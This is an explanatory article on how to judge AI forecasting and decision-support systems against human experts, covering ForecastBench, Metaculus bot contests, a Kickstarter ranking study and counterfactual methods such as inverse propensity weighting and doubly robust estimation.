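In the newest comparison with people, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI systems, but by so little that luck could easily explain it (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The other main comparison, the ForecastBench benchmark, still uses human predictions from July 2024. Its organisers planned to collect new ones in autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

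### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use forecasts, runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting websites, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes from templates using regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. A round works as follows:

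1. Ten days before forecasts are due, the organisers fix the questions and record the current market price of each market question.
2. Entrants receive the questions, including those prices, and submit their probabilities.
3. A program checks every night which questions have been settled, as Epoch AI describes, and the scores change accordingly.
4. An entrant's results on dataset questions appear on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days. The main leaderboard, which also counts market questions, adds new entrants after 50 days.

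The 50-day wait exists because early scores depend on the few questions that settle quickly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data and code, explains that rankings on market questions have mostly stabilised by then. They still aren't final, since only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there.

Entrants in different rounds answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the entrant's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Let $d$ be the average of these differences, which is negative if the entrant did better than the market. The *Brier Index* then converts it to a scale on which higher is better:

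$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{C + d}\right),$$

where $C$ is the market's average squared error over all the market questions. Someone who always says 50% gets an index of 50, and perfect foresight gets 100. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the results of AI models.

The superforecasters beat the market, but without the adjustment they would seem to have done worse. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had been settled, and their average squared error was 0.0830, compared with the market's overall average, $C$, of 0.0769. Their questions were harder than usual, and the market's own error on them was 0.1003. They therefore beat the market by 0.0173, which gives them an index of 75.6.

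Index scores from different dates aren't comparable, because $C$ changes as more questions settle. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The leading AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 76.6 in August. Comparing that with the superforecasters' April score would wrongly suggest that the superforecasters were well ahead.

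### What the parity result means

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its comparison with the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

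These figures don't prove that the AI systems are as good as the superforecasters, because a test with too few questions would also fail to find a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' lead over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which is wide enough that the test could miss the 0.01 difference a constant ten-point error makes. The overall score also gives the 57 market questions the same weight as 521 dataset questions, so it is less certain than one would expect from the total number of questions.

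The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the rankings may shift as more questions settle, and that its comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It also considers the results better evidence that AI has caught up than that it has moved ahead.

The evidence for AI is stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July. The institute considers these questions easier for AI because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened, so it gave more weight to the market questions. Cassi's system had just become the first named AI entrant to rank above the superforecasters on those.

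### Good Judgment's objections

A week later, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the announcement. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of its objections are sound.

ForecastBench's human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. People predicted events that were then in the future, and ForecastBench compares their lead over the market of that time with AI systems' lead over today's market. The comparison is fair only if the market is equally hard to beat in both periods, and it may have become harder. *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, in Hürriyet Daily News, describes a flood of AI use on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, which may have made prices more accurate. In that case, ForecastBench would underrate today's AI systems. But today's superforecasters can also use AI for their research, so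 they may be better than they were in 2024.

Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained instead that the comparison favors the superforecasters. ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median of 39 superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than any one member. Both complaints are reasonable. The median is probably less accurate than a team that discusses the questions and more accurate than one superforecaster working alone, so a buyer should ask which of these the AI would replace.

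Good Judgment's most serious objection is that nobody has shown whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or mostly repeat the market's. The institute itself had reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

It also cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters did better. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied slightly over 90%. They were right, but this is weak evidence, because if the market's figure was 92%, the outcome favours the superforecasters by only 1/0.92, or about 1.09 to 1. If there had been no cut, their logarithmic score would have been minus infinity.

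The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded the problem with the 2024 forecasts and promised a new round of human forecasts. According to Dominus, it also publishes a separate leaderboard that excludes systems given the market price. Good Judgment doubts that another round like the last one would settle much. It wants a continuing contest in which real decision-makers supply the questions and forecasters can update their answers.

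### Beating the price in the question

Dominus tested the copying objection by asking whether entrants would have done better by submitting the market price unchanged. The analysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 settled market questions each. By 11 August 2026, 442 entries had done significantly worse than the market price, and none had done significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

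The price that ForecastBench gives entrants is ten days old when forecasts are due, and newer prices are more accurate. These are the scores on market questions:

| Forecast | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Market price given to entrants | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI systems, given the price | 68.1 |
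| The same systems without the price | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | 50 |

ForecastBench's own systems were barely better than someone who always says 50% when they didn't have the market price. Seeing the price improved their score by about 16 points, but they would have scored higher by repeating it. Anyone who saw only their score of 68.1 might credit them with accuracy that came from the market price.

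Dominus describes the count of 442 as a comparison with the price that entrants received, but the calculation uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which subtract the error of the newer price and so set a harder test. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard because entrants on the main leaderboard have tools, and an entrant that can search the web may be able to look it up. On the leaderboard, 69 of the 273 entries scored higher than the older price, though this count makes no allowance for luck. The 527 entries also include many old or weak systems, so the total is weak evidence of how well the best ones perform.

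Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market. Their p-values were 0.004 and 0.017, which would be good evidence from a single test planned in advance. But with 527 tests, a lone winner needs a p-value below about 0.0001. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without this stricter threshold, because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on many of the same questions. Only questions settled after the July announcement provide a fresh test.

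AI can therefore match people without demonstrably beating the market. Two forecasters who both submit the market price get identical scores, but neither adds any information. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored above the market price, so they do appear to have added some. But their leads over the market are uncertain, and the difference between their scores is smaller than either lead.

A forecast that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful if combining the two is more accurate than the price alone. Vaticinus Research, a little-known firm, tested this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) and found that leading models added almost nothing, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The superforecaster result comes from the same single round in 2024, so it is as uncertain as the others.

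None of this shows how many systems copy the market price. In one of the top 30 entries, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But half of all market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and independent forecasters would mostly agree on those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one explained a forecast by writing that the market's 36% seemed about right.

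Someone who already has a market price needs to know whether the AI improves on it. Most organisations have no such price for their own decisions. For example, a purchasing manager has no prediction market on whether a particular valve order will be late, so a system that needs a market price to do well may be of little use to them.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. In spring 2026, AI systems ("bots") answered 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. The bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through good luck on the 99 shared ones. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half.

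The score for a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals' probability. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
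|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that, on a typical question, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 41% instead of 50%. A score of −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The 95% confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better than the professionals or moderately worse. The improvement since mid-2025 is much too large for chance to explain.

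This is better evidence of parity than the ForecastBench result, because people and AI answered the same questions at about the same time. It also partly answers Good Judgment's objection about discussion. But the parity is for a team of bots, and a buyer usually gets a single bot. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Wilson reports that by summer only four did.

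Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. The summer team of ten scored −0.26, but all 274 bots together scored −12.08, because the many weak bots outweighed the strong ones.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup attracts more publicity. In September 2026, an AI system won this seasonal contest for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

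If one entrant in ten were an AI, all entrants were equally skilled, and each place were filled independently of the others, the chance of three or more AI systems in the top five would be under 1%. Finding three there is therefore good evidence that the leading AI systems beat the typical entrant, but much weaker evidence that they beat the best people, who may not have entered.

It also doesn't show which system is best. The Cup has only about 50 questions, and Aldous's simulations showed that even a much longer contest can reward a lucky forecaster over a more accurate one. Telling the Future (2026) compares the Cup to exhibition matches, a credible admission because its author works with Preseen, which benefits from good Cup results.

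The scoring may also help AI. Entrants earn points for being closest to the right answer for longest, so they benefit from updating a forecast as soon as the news changes. Telling the Future describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. A volunteer with a job might judge the evidence just as well but take a week to find it. This speed is an advantage for a company that wants timely forecasts, but it isn't evidence of better judgement.

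A forecaster can also rank high by copying. Metaculus often reveals the crowd's combined forecast while a question is open, and that forecast has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016. Someone who copied it would usually beat most other people. A useful report of the Cup would therefore show how far each leading AI system finished above the crowd's forecast.

Four months is also too short to test predictions about the next several years. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic told the Hindustan Times that people probably still have an edge on those predictions, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check. The Cup's results also don't show that AI can predict the effects of a decision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers found in about 2025 that AI systems did much worse on questions like "if this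 happens, how likely is that?"

### Thirty crowdfunding projects

Business decisions often require choosing between options rather than estimating the probability of one event. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested this kind of choice with 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. All the projects had launched after the AI models' training cutoffs and were still raising money when the forecasts were made public.

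Each of 19 models read summaries of 30 projects, each about 500 words long, that left out the projects' names and the amounts raised so far. The models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, and a project's number of wins determined its rank. Together, 346 managers made the same comparisons, with each person judging three pairs. Three investors with business school training ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, without using AI or the internet.

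A rank correlation measures how well a predicted order matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for a random order.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The 870 comparisons involve only 30 outcomes, so the test is smaller than it looks. One surprise success changes the right answer for all 29 pairs that include it. A standard approximation for 30 cases gives a 95% range of about 0.5 to 0.9 for the best model's correlation and 0.1 to 0.7 for the best investor's.

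The model's lead over the managers is convincing, with a p-value of 0.001 that remains significant after correcting for the 19 models tried. Its lead over the best investor has a p-value of 0.063, which misses the usual 5% threshold even without a correction. The best model and the best of the three investors were probably both a little lucky. The three investors were also current or recent business students, so they can't represent the best venture capitalists.

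The ranking of the people also depends on the measure. Csaszar and colleagues calculated how much money each forecaster's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. The managers' choices raised 85% of that amount, and the best investor's raised 50%. One project raised $481,926, more than a third of the total for all 30, so this score depends heavily on whether a forecaster picked one or two big successes. An investor would care about that, but 30 projects include too few big successes to show who is good at finding them.

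A second test on 26 projects included only AI models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest, although the correlations were slightly lower. The models' rankings in the two tests were only moderately correlated (0.54). The second test makes it more likely that the leading models have real skill at this task, but it can't confirm that they beat people, and neither test can reliably separate the top few models.

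Both tests also lack an obvious baseline, which is to rank projects by the money they have already raised. Anyone looking at a live Kickstarter page can see that figure, and it is probably a good guide to the final amount. Hiding it made the comparison between people and models fair, but an investor choosing among live projects would need to know whether the model beats that ranking.

### Keeping a live record

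An organisation can keep a similar record of its own decisions. The valve company's buyers should forecast the same orders as the system, at the same time and with the tools they normally use, including AI. Their results from two years ago aren't an adequate comparison, because the orders, the suppliers and the buyers' methods may all have changed since then. The company should repeat the comparison at regular intervals and whenever it changes the system.

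The baseline should include any forecast that the company gives the system. Suppose the system sees the buyer's estimate before making its own, and the average Brier scores (lower is better) are as follows:

| Forecast of late delivery | Brier score | System's improvement on it |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's rate of late orders | 0.24 | 29% |
| Buyer's estimate, which the system saw | 0.18 | 6% |
| System | 0.17 | |

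A vendor could truthfully advertise the 29% improvement, but most of it came from the buyer, and the system itself added 6%. Similarly, an AI that reads a scan together with the radiologist's report should have to be more accurate than the report alone.

The record also has to include every version of the system and every question it should have answered. In the spring bot contest, Metaculus ranked entrants by their total score instead of their average, partly because a few lucky forecasts can produce a high average. FutureSearch's bot answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Its average would have put it in the top five, but its total put it 41st. ForecastBench requires entrants to answer at least 95% of the questions and enters 50% for any missing forecast.

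Entering 50% for a missing forecast is too harsh if a company's orders are rarely late. The company should instead enter whatever estimate it would use when the system doesn't answer, such as the buyer's own.

Absurd answers should stay in the record too. Metaculus automatically rejects numerical forecasts that put almost all their probability outside the permitted range, so some of the bots' worst mistakes don't count against their scores. A purchasing manager who receives such an answer may have to discard it and start again, and the record should show how often that happens.

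## Estimating what the other choice would have brought

A recommendation is harder to score than a forecast because an evaluator sees only the outcome of the chosen option. If the valve company orders from supplier B, the warehouse log won't show how supplier A would have delivered. The outcome the other option would have had is called a *counterfactual outcome*, and the evaluator has to estimate it from other cases.

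The obvious method, comparing the cases where people followed the advice with the cases where they didn't, can make a worthless system look excellent. Suppose a system picks one of two valve suppliers at random. With either supplier, standard valves arrive late 5% of the time and custom valves 40% of the time. The manager usually follows the system on standard orders and usually overrules it on custom ones, so the orders where the manager followed it are late less often, even though its advice made no difference.

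| Advice | Standard orders (late) | Custom orders (late) | Late overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 160 (8) | 40 (16) | 12% |
| Ignored | 40 (2) | 160 (64) | 33% |

A vendor could truthfully report that deliveries were late almost three times as often when the manager ignored the advice. If the manager had instead followed the advice mainly on custom orders, the same random picks would have looked harmful.

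### Outcomes that only one decision reveals

In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant goes free until the trial. The court can find out whether a released defendant commits another crime, but nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, because the outcome is visible only in cases where someone made a certain decision.

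*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer approved an applicant whom the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. But when the officer refused an applicant whom the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. A lender that wants to find good borrowers its staff overlook therefore has no repayment data on them.

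Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, got round part of this problem by using differences between judges. Courts assign many cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release more people than others. In an invented example, a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, 90 of whom commit a crime, and the strict judge releases 800, 70 of whom do. The algorithm ranks the lenient judge's 900 by risk, and the evaluator removes the 100 riskiest, as if the court had jailed them too. If 40 of those 100 committed a crime, then 50 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's jailing rate, but 50 of the people released commit a crime instead of 70. The calculation uses only outcomes that the court recorded.

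In one of the study's simulations, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without raising crime. Judges may care about more than the total number of crimes, so Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other measures. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could do this while reducing racial disparities.

The comparison between judges depends on several assumptions. If lenient judges receive milder cases, the people they release will be safer whatever the algorithm does. The comparison also counts the 100 people the lenient judge had already jailed as the algorithm's choices, so the algorithm will look too good if lenient judges are better than strict ones at spotting danger in person. The method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did. Both headline figures, however, involve releasing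 some people whom judges had jailed, so they depend partly on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

An evaluator who doesn't want to make such estimates can work out the best and worst cases instead. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this with 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between demanding cash bail and releasing people on a signature. A formula used the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases. In the other half, the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations as follows:

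| | Formula recommends release | Formula recommends cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge releases | 510 | 195 |
| Judge demands cash bail | 89 | 149 |

D'Amour calls cases like the 89 the "ambiguous set", because nobody knows what these people would have done if the judge had released them. The formula could have been right about all 89 or wrong about all of them. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the possible difference in error rates spans 178 cases out of 943, or 19 percentage points. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed this range by also using the cases in which the judge had seen the recommendation.

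Even so, they could tell that the formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting violent crime. For example, if 10% of the 195 people whom the judge released against the formula's recommendation went on to commit a violent crime, the formula would be right about roughly 20 of them and wrong about the other 175. Even if it were right about all 89 ambiguous cases, it would still make about 67 more mistakes than the judge.

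This count treats a violent crime as no worse than a needless demand for bail. If a violent crime counted ten times as much, the 195 cases would slightly favour the formula, and the result would depend on the 89 that nobody can see. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model did worse than the judge, though they used interim data and a model from 2024 or earlier.

The Wisconsin result is compatible with Kleinberg's. The Wisconsin formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%, so the formula did worse partly because it was stricter. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same jailing rate, which tests whether it picks the right people to jail.

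### Weighting past decisions

Hospitals and companies often have records in which people sometimes did what a new system would advise and sometimes didn't. *Inverse propensity weighting* uses the matching cases to estimate what would happen if everyone followed the advice. It weights each matching case by one divided by the probability of the decision made, so that the case also represents similar cases in which people decided differently.

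Let $x_i$ be what the record shows about patient $i$, $a_i$ the treatment the doctor chose, $r_i$ the outcome, and $\pi(x_i)$ the treatment the system advises. If doctors choose treatment $a$ for such patients with probability $p(a \mid x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i,$$

where the symbol $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the doctor's choice matches the advice and 0 if it doesn't. To see why this works, take patients with the same record, whose average outcome under the advised treatment would be $v$. Each has a probability $p$ of having received that treatment. A patient who received it contributes $r_i/p$, which averages $v/p$, and everyone else contributes zero. The expected contribution is $p \times v/p = v$, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

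Suppose a system recommends a drug for all 1,000 patients with an illness. In the past, doctors gave it to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones.

| Group | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild cases | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| 500 severe cases | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

The drug helped both the sicker and the less sick patients. It looks harmful in the plain averages only because doctors gave it mostly to the sicker ones. Of the patients who took it, 67% recovered (335 out of 500), compared with 80% of those who didn't (400 out of 500).

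With weighting, each mild patient who took the drug counts as 1/0.2 = 5 patients, and each severe one as 1/0.8 = 1.25. The estimated recovery rate if everyone takes the drug is (95 × 5 + 240 × 1.25)/1,000 = 77.5%. The same calculation for patients who didn't take it gives (360 × 1.25 + 40 × 5)/1,000 = 65%, so the drug adds 12.5 percentage points.

We can use the same table to score other advice. A system that recommended the drug only for severe cases would match the treatment of the 400 severe patients who took the drug and the 400 mild patients who didn't. The estimate for this system is (240 × 1.25 + 360 × 1.25)/1,000 = 75%.

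Large weights make the estimate less certain, because a few patients then stand in for many others. This is commonly measured by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is each matching patient's weight. In the example, the 500 patients who took the drug provide about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated an algorithm that chose drugs to prevent further strokes, using the records of 44,894 Korean patients. The effective sample size was only about 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total, so Rhee ruled out weighting as a way to judge the algorithm.

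### Combining weights with a model

Another approach is to build a model that predicts each patient's outcome under the advised treatment, and then average the predictions. This has less random variation than weighting, but any error in the model goes straight into the answer. The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted matching cases to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, adapted it to the scoring of decision rules:

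$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ m(x_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]}{p(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\bigl(r_i - m(x_i)\bigr) \right],$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's prediction for the advised treatment.

In the drug example, suppose the model correctly predicts 60% recovery for severe cases but predicts 80% for mild cases, whose true rate is 95%. Its predictions average 70%. Of the 100 mild patients who took the drug, 95 recovered, 15 more than predicted. Each counts as five patients, so the correction is 15 × 5/1,000, or 7.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true 77.5%.

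Now suppose the evaluator also has the wrong probability, and believes that doctors gave the drug to 25% of mild cases instead of 20%. The three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate with the right probability | With the wrong probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% | 70% |
| Weighting alone | 77.5% | 68% |
| Doubly robust | 77.5% | 76% |

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. Dudík and colleagues prove that if both are wrong, its bias is the average across cases of the model's error times the relative error in the probability. Here the model is 15 points too low for mild cases, which are half of the total, and the relative error in the probability is 1 − 0.20/0.25 = 0.2. The bias is therefore 15 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5 points.

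### Reasons that nobody wrote down

All these calculations assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, but doctors notice things they don't write down. Suppose a drug has no effect, and half of severe patients are frail, but the records don't show frailty. Frail patients recover 20% of the time and the others 60%. If doctors give the drug to 70% of frail patients and 90% of the others, 42.5% of treated patients recover but only 30% of untreated ones. Weighting by severity can't remove this gap, because all these patients count as severe. A doubly robust estimate has the same problem, since its model and its probabilities come from the same incomplete records.

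Evaluators often respond by calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. Rhee's study shows why this isn't enough. In the standard evaluation, the algorithm appeared slightly better than the doctors, by 0.0069 on a scale where 1 is the full range of disability. With an added penalty for patients who got worse in the first days, the advantage rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002. The check for hidden causes was reassuring, since only an extremely strong one could have explained the advantage.

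But the records did include how sick patients were when they arrived. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and end up more disabled, so the outcome measure mixed the effects of the illness with those of the treatment. Rhee used each patient's condition on arrival to predict their outcome, then scored the treatment only on the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The algorithm's advantage fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). The adjustment may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, so this doesn't prove that the algorithm is useless, but its advantage would be tiny either way.

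Rhee also found that an algorithm should not be used to evaluate its own choices. Across about 450 training runs, the algorithms' estimates of how well their choices would work were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate model fitted to evaluate those choices.

### Advice that nobody has followed before

Weighting works only if there are past cases in which someone did what the system now advises. Suppose doctors had never given the drug to mild patients. The formula would count every mild patient as zero, giving an estimate of 240 × 1.25/1,000 = 30% instead of the true 77.5%. The doubly robust method would use the model's prediction of 80% for mild patients, with no cases to correct it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that weighting leaves out exactly the benefit expected from the untried actions, and that more data of the same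 kind doesn't correct this.

This is the most serious limit for a system that has gone beyond expert practice. Where the system agrees with experts, the records contain plenty of matching cases, but the experts would have made those choices anyway. Its most valuable advice may be something no expert has tried, which we can't test using the records.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three partial remedies. The evaluator can forbid actions that have never been tried, use a model to predict their results, or allow only systems that seldom depart from past practice. They found the last particularly effective for learning good rules from old data. But forbidding or limiting new actions excludes or restricts the very choices that would make a better-than-expert system useful, and a model's predictions about untried actions are guesses until someone tries those actions.

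Fixed cutoffs sometimes provide a natural comparison. If a bank lends to every applicant with a credit score of 600 or more and refuses everyone else, it treats applicants with scores of 599 and 601 differently even though they are nearly alike. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) builds an estimator on such comparisons. These comparisons provide information about applicants near the cutoff, but very little about someone with a score of 450.

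The shortage of matches gets worse when treatment involves a series of decisions. Suppose doctors adjust a patient's treatment every four hours for three days, and each decision has a 70% chance of matching what the system would have advised. All 18 decisions will match for only about one patient in 600. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) warns that most patients get a weight of zero unless the system's advice is very similar to what doctors already do.

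*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed around this limit. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes several of 25 possible treatment combinations, and a separate model picks the one with the best predicted long-term outcome. For patients whose records were held back from training, the system did better than the clinicians by 0.214 on a score of patients' outcomes, according to the doubly robust estimate (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

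That result is promising, but the effective sample size was still low for every version that departed from clinicians' practice. Keeping the system's proposals closer to what clinicians already do makes the estimate more reliable, but it also limits how much the system can improve on their decisions.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

When the records contain no matching cases, a decision-maker may ask an AI to forecast the outcome of each option. The wording of the question determines which kind of forecast the AI should give. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome in the cases where something happens, while a *causal forecast* gives its probability if someone makes that thing happen. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win the next election. A bad economy might help them win and then continue, so the answer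 could be yes even if their victory does no harm.

In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than \$1 billion in damage, with and without a US law to pause the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026. The answers were 62% with the law and 8% without it, as if the pause would make a disaster about eight times more likely. Claude explained that such a law had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and that Congress would probably pass it only after a severe shock.

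Both forecasts could be right even if the law had no effect. These invented figures would produce them:

| | Severe shock (2% chance) | No shock (98% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 0.3% |
| Chance of a disaster, with or without the law | 75% | 7% |

The law then has a 1.5% chance of passing, and a shock has occurred in about 80% of the cases where it passes. The chance of a disaster is therefore 62% where the law passes and 8% where it doesn't. But if legislators decided by tossing a coin, the chance of a disaster would be about 8% either way.

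In general, let $z$ stand for other circumstances, such as whether there is a shock. The two kinds of forecast weight these circumstances differently:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z \mid X), \qquad P(Y \mid \text{do}(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, z)\,P(z).$$

The conditional forecast on the left weights each circumstance by how common it is when $X$ happens, while the causal forecast on the right weights it by how common it is overall. The causal forecast is valid if $z$ includes every common cause of $X$ and $Y$. Inverse propensity weighting makes the same adjustment using past cases.

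An AI could make a causal forecast by working through the combinations of circumstances one at a time. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which are too many for a person to work through but require little computation from an AI. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company does something similar, but that no study has measured how well it works. The AI could also leave out an important circumstance, just as a hospital's records can leave out frailty.

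FutureSearch sells a simpler method. It tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with someone who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome of each option separately. The company says this works only if there is one identifiable decision-maker who supplies the relevant background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A charity deciding whether to fund an applicant usually meets these conditions, but a legislature usually doesn't. FutureSearch says it hasn't fixed the AI disaster example. Its evidence for the method is that the forecaster's reasoning looks like that of a good human adviser. The forecaster's track record covers ordinary forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the causal forecasts are right.

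### Replaying a game with one thing changed

The Forecasting Research Institute found a setting in which researchers can observe what follows from each option in a decision. In the computer game Freeciv, several civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can save a game, change one thing in a copy and continue both versions. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), AI models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60 and forecast what would happen between turns 90 and 270.

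For the causal test, the researchers either switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold. They scored two forecasts from each model, one made with information about the change and one without, against what happened in the altered game. All nine models scored better on average with the information, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

These gains show that the models adjusted their forecasts in roughly the right direction, but some of that may be easy, since it takes little insight to predict that a civilisation with 500 more gold will be richer for a while. In a control experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition to the questions hardly changed the model's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 without one). With the real switch to a republic, the score was 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have earned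 by always saying 50%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if", but that doesn't mean it predicted the consequences well.

Lee and colleagues describe the causal results as a demonstration, and the experiment tried only two changes. Each altered game also had a single ending, which reflects chance as well as the change. They suggest replaying the same position many times with different random events to show how often each outcome follows. There is no useful human comparison yet. In a small pilot on ordinary forecasts, the combined answers of ten people scored no better than spreading the probability evenly across the options.

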